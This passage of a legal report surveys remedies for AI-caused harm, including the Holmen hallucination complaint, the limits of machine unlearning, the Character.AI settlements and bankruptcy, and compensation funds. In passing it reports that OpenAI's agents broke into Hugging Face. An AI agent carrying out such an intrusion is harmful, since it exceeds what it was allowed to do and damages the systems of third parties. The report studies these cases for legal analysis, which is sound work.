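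At the federal level, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers, while leaving states free to adopt stronger protections. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need another Democratic partner to reintroduce it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, faces the same deadline. It would instead shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models. It would not affect the patient's claim, because she used the assistant directly rather than through a professional.

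After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman proposed a much narrower liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. Unless it were broader, it would not help the patient or the applicant.

Congress could also stop states from passing laws like the model bill. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and ordinary negligence and product liability claims do not depend on AI-specific statutes. The model bill would be easier to block than those claims, because the House's ban exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. Uuk, summarising the Financial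 Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A federal ban on state AI laws therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025, but a federal liability act would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

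## What a successful claimant can obtain

A claimant who proves her case gets only the relief that the law she relied on provides. The Product Liability Directive provides only money, so the patient could win her €40,000 while the assistant keeps approving the same painkiller. Other laws let a court or regulator order a correction, a new decision, a change to the product or the deletion of a model. Such an order works only against a company that controls the relevant part of the system.

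| Relief | Who can carry it out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Any liable company, or its insurer | Permanently, but it helps only the claimant |
| Correction of a false output | The integrator in its own product, the developer in the model | Until someone changes the model or the filter |
| New decision | The deployer | For that one decision |
| Change to the product | The integrator, or the developer if the fault is in the model | As long as an order or the company's own policy requires it |
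| Deletion or retraining | Whoever holds the weights | Permanently for that version, but not for copies that others have downloaded |

### Money and new decisions

Under the 1985 product liability directive, member states could cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items at €70 million. The new Directive drops that option. This could matter for a general-purpose model, because one flaw can injure people through thousands of products.

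Money does little for the applicant, who wants a flat. If the ranking counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, he can contest it and ask for a person to review it. Only the landlord can carry out that review, and it won't help if the reviewer relies on the same ranking or someone else has already moved in. Equality law gives judges other options. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice suggested a published finding of discrimination, an order to stop it, or damages. The case concerned a Belgian firm whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants.

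Claimants can sometimes obtain more than a new decision. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a lawsuit by tenants. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scoring, which protects people who never sued as well.

### The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

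Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and had received a 21-year prison sentence. In the complaint it filed for him, noyb (2025) points out that the answer got his home town and the number of his sons right, which made the rest more believable. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply.

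In March 2025, the complainant asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. He also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data, and suggested a fine. He did not ask for compensation, which only a court can award under the GDPR.

noyb's complaint against OpenAI is still undecided. noyb had directed it at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office was a way to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The regulator, the Data Protection Commission, took over the case anyway. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* confirms that the regulator was still handling the complaint in October 2026. noyb's case record listed it as pending in late November, 20 months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025.

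The wait may not shorten soon. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that contacts to the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025, largely because people now use language models to draft their complaints. An EU regulation adopted in 2025 sets a 15-month deadline for most cross-border investigations, but it applies only from April 2027.

The false story seems to have disappeared without an order. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer gives that answer, and noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. If so, the underlying model might still invent the story when it does not search. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, reporters could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Without the full chat history, they also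 could not rule out that earlier messages had influenced the original answer, though noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off. Holmen therefore cannot easily show that the error persists, even though OpenAI has not shown that it is gone.

### Why a model cannot simply forget

A newspaper can correct its online archive by editing one article, but a language model has no separate file on Holmen to edit, because its information is spread over billions of weights that also contribute to answers on other subjects. The story about Holmen may not have come from any document, since a model can generate one by combining patterns from its training data on Norwegian names, towns and crime reports. In that case, the error comes from the model's tendency to fabricate details when it has little information on a subject, and there is no false record to delete.

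Even true information about a person is hard to find in training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions of the person. It found no match for the complainant's address. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training, but this did not change the models it had already trained. The regulator closed the case 19 months after the complaint, when the complainant did not respond to a final letter.

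Researchers have tried to solve this problem with machine unlearning, further training that pushes a finished model away from a fact or behaviour. The results so far would not reassure a court. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) took models that had been trained to unlearn a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that after unlearning designed to protect a model's other abilities, about 21% of the unwanted knowledge remained. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. An integrator could therefore restore an unlearned fact by accident when compressing or fine-tuning the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most unlearning methods hide knowledge, which suggests that the problem persists.

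Keeping the material out of the training data works better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models without texts on dangerous biology, and these models resisted 10,000 steps of later training on the subject. But this method requires training a new model, and it cannot remove a story that was never in the data.

Companies often use an output filter, which checks the text before the user sees it. In a dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, heise online reports. noyb's complaint about that date was still pending after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

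A company can filter a claimant's name out of a chatbot's answers quickly and cheaply, but the remedy is crude. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*), but he did not go ahead. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name or one of several others. That stops the false accusation, but also every true statement about him and about anyone who shares his name. The block did not apply to companies that used the same models through OpenAI's API, and a filter in ChatGPT cannot affect models that people run on their own computers.

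The patient's problem is easier to fix than Holmen's, because nobody has to remove anything from the model. The integrator can add a drug-interaction check outside the model. This protects the insurer's members while the check stays in place, but not people who ask the same question in other products. The developer could improve the model for everyone, although an integrator's fine-tuning might undo the improvement.

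A court could deal with this by ordering a result instead of a method, so that the order still makes sense after the integrator replaces the model. For example, it could require each new version of the assistant to answer the patient's question 3,000 times without approving the painkiller. Passing would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on that question is below 0.1%. The test should vary the wording of the question, so that the integrator cannot pass by fixing the assistant's response to a single wording.

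### What the chatbot cases have produced

The American chatbot injury cases have so far led mainly to settlements. On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle with Megan Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The agreement was at first only "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

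The terms were not available when Duffy reported on the settlements, so it was unclear how much the families would receive, how much of it Google would pay, and whether either company had promised to change anything. A trial might have established how far Google contributed to the app and what its staff knew about the risks. The families may have had good reasons to settle, but other claimants learned little that they could use.

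Character.AI did change its product before the settlement, announcing in autumn 2025 that it would stop letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But the company adopted this rule voluntarily and could drop it. When it went bankrupt a year later, 40 state attorneys general warned that its restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

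Meta's settlement with a group of states in August 2026 imposes binding duties to protect young users of Facebook and Instagram. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important decisions about how to apply and evaluate those duties have yet to be made. The states now suing OpenAI could seek something similar. But Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, so the courts could order different changes to the same product.

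### Proposals for binding changes

Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, set out what such orders should contain. They reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders, many from outside the technology industry, and concluded that damages alone rarely change how a company behaves, especially if it can easily afford them. One of the three organisations behind the framework is Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing OpenAI, so it partly reflects what claimants' lawyers want. It recommends combining three kinds of order:

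- Prevention changes the product itself. A court could ban a harmful feature, or require that minors get a version of a chatbot that does not mimic a human unless someone changes the setting. Defaults matter because most people never change them.
- Mitigation gives users tools, such as parental controls and a way to report harm that sets deadlines for the company's response. Few people use such tools, so the framework does not rely on them alone.
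- Governance changes how the company makes decisions and lets outsiders check them. The proposals include a senior compliance officer, an independent monitor and a public collection of documents from the litigation. The company might also have to keep a random group of users out of its product changes, to measure whether those changes cause harm.

The framework leaves out two popular measures. Staff training appears in many American consent orders but has not been shown to improve how companies design products. Asking users for consent does little because people tire of the requests and stop reading them.

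These proposals are sensible, and public documents would disclose some of what a confidential settlement keeps secret. But the proposals work best against a company that controls its whole product, as Character.AI did. In the patient's case, a monitor at the integrator could check every update to the assistant and still not know that the developer was planning to change the model.

### Deleting or retraining a model

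The most drastic order requires a company to delete a model. America's Federal Trade Commission has issued such orders in several cases since 2019. Chapman and colleagues describe its order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which required the company to delete the images its facial recognition system had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The European Data Protection Board stated in December 2024 that national authorities may order a developer to erase a model if it was unlawfully trained on personal data.

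The cost depends on whether the court means the integrator's fine-tuned model or the developer's original model. At $2 per chip-hour, the integrator could remove the harmful conversations from its data and repeat its 21 hours of fine-tuning for about $42. Repeating the developer's original training would cost about $14 million, and deleting the original model would disrupt thousands of products whose users had no complaint. A court is unlikely to consider either proportionate to one wrong answer about a painkiller.

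Deletion is also hard to verify. Chapman and colleagues concede that nobody can easily confirm that a company has destroyed all the data and every model derived from it, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff and skills to check.

Deleting data can destroy evidence. Character.AI's bankruptcy plan included selling the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, at an auction set for 1 December 2026. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026). Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review it, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). Deleting the chats would protect those users' privacy, but a family that had not yet sued might need them to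 prove its case. As a partial answer, Chapman and colleagues suggest letting users download their own data before a company deletes it.

### Routes that do not need an individual lawsuit

An injured person can also seek a remedy without suing alone.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can produce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative action under Directive (EU) 2020/1828 | An approved body, such as a consumer organisation | An order to stop, compensation, repair or a refund | Covers only breaches of listed EU laws |
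| Complaint to a national authority (Article 85 of the AI Act) | Anyone | An investigation, a fine, or an order to fix or withdraw a system | No compensation |
| Complaint to the EU's AI Office (Article 89 of the AI Act) | A company that builds on a general-purpose model | An investigation of the developer, a fine, or a demand to restrict or recall the model | No compensation, and closed to the patient |
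| Complaint to a company | Usually any customer | Whatever the company agrees to, including money or a correction | Cannot bind other companies in the chain |

A representative action would suit the patient best if the assistant had given many other members the same answer. The directive covers product liability law, data protection law and the AI Act, among others. If a consumer organisation asks only for an order to stop, it does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. The people it represents normally pay none of the costs.

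The directive also allows a court in a representative action to order a third party to disclose evidence, if the organisation bringing the action has presented the evidence reasonably available to it. Under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, the patient can get documents only from companies she has sued. A consumer organisation suing the insurer could therefore ask for the developer's test results without suing the developer.

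Compensation is harder to win this way because causation varies from person to person. Some members would have taken the painkiller even if warned. An organisation could not act for the applicant under the Race Equality Directive, because the list omits it. It could act for him only over a breach of a law on the list, such as a breach of the GDPR by the landlord.

Complaints under the AI Act are cheaper but weaker. A national authority must take a complaint under Article 85 into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a particular result. The integrator can complain under Article 89, but it would have to name the rule it thinks the developer broke and explain why. It may also hesitate to report a supplier it cannot easily replace.

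A complaint to the insurer is the patient's fastest route, and the insurer can pay her or fix its app without admitting anything. It should not be her only step, because the time limit for suing may keep running while she waits for a reply.

### A fund modelled on vaccines

A compensation fund pays injured people without making them sue the company. The best-known model is the American programme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

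A claimant files against the federal government, and the manufacturer takes no part. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People whose injuries are not in the table must prove causation themselves. The programme caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, and it pays the legal fees of losing claimants who had a reasonable basis for their claim.

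*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The article presents such funds as a useful complement to fault-based liability, because lawsuits take years and the cause of an AI harm may never be known for certain. With a fund, the patient would not have to argue over logs and model versions, and she would be paid even if the integrator had gone bankrupt.

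But vaccines are a small number of standard products with well-studied side effects. A general-purpose model has no standard use, and its possible harms range from bleeding to lost savings. Even for the patient's injury, a presumption would be expensive. If a fund paid for every bleed among people taking both drugs, the Danish figures suggest that about 45% of its money would go to bleeds that the painkiller did not cause. It would also pay people who would have taken the painkiller regardless of what the assistant said.

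A tax on AI companies also gives a developer no reason to be more careful than its competitors unless the rate depends on how well its models do in tests. Tran adds the political objection that vaccines protect even people who never take them, and public money is harder to justify for the risks of a private technology without such a benefit. The tax would answer this objection if it covered the whole cost.

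A fund can also compensate very few people if its rules are strict. Americans injured by COVID-19 vaccines had to use a different federal programme, which has no comparable table for these injuries, pays no legal fees and gives people only a year to file. By mid-2025 it had paid fewer than 50 of more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up a more modest scheme, preferably not funded by public revenue. It would compensate people who get nothing because no company can be held liable, or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Such a scheme would help the patient if her integrator and insurer had both failed, but not someone who cannot prove a defect, because the damage must still come from a defective product.

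That seems a better starting point than copying the vaccine programme. A country could later add a short table for harms that doctors understand well, such as bleeding after an AI assistant approved a drug combination that the package leaflet warns against.

### From judgment to payment

A judgment does not guarantee payment, and claimants can face obstacles before they reach court. Many American injury lawyers charge nothing if they lose and take a third or more of the award if they win. That makes it possible to sue over a teenager's death, but few lawyers would accept the applicant's €6,000 claim on those terms.

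Time limits can end a claim while the claimant waits for somebody else to act. A complaint to a regulator does not usually stop the clock, so someone in Holmen's position should check how long he has left to go to court. A representative action seeking an order to stop the conduct suspends the time limit for the consumers concerned. The Directive extends its ten-year limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

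A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others, but many developers are American, and no treaty in force requires American courts to enforce it. Most US states enforce foreign money judgments under their own laws, but a 2010 federal law bars enforcement of foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free-speech standards. If Holmen won damages for defamation in Norway, he might have to collect them from the developer's assets in Europe. Large developers have such assets, but a smaller one may have only an authorised representative with little money of its own.

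Even a famous defendant can become insolvent. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions its lawsuits. It owed more than $50 million, and the opening bid for its assets was $20 million. At that price, creditors would receive at most 40 cents on the dollar if they all ranked equally. In practice, injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

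A bankruptcy filing also halts lawsuits against the company, though not normally those against its co-defendants. Under the Directive, each liable company owes the patient the full amount, so the patient has a strong reason to sue more than one.

The integrator's own insurance might pay, but the Directive does not require it to have any. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company can therefore have general liability insurance that does not cover claims over its chatbot's output. Tran notes that major insurers are also piloting policies designed for chatbot errors. A health insurer that buys an assistant should ask to see such a policy before signing, because otherwise it may have to pay for the integrator's mistakes itself.
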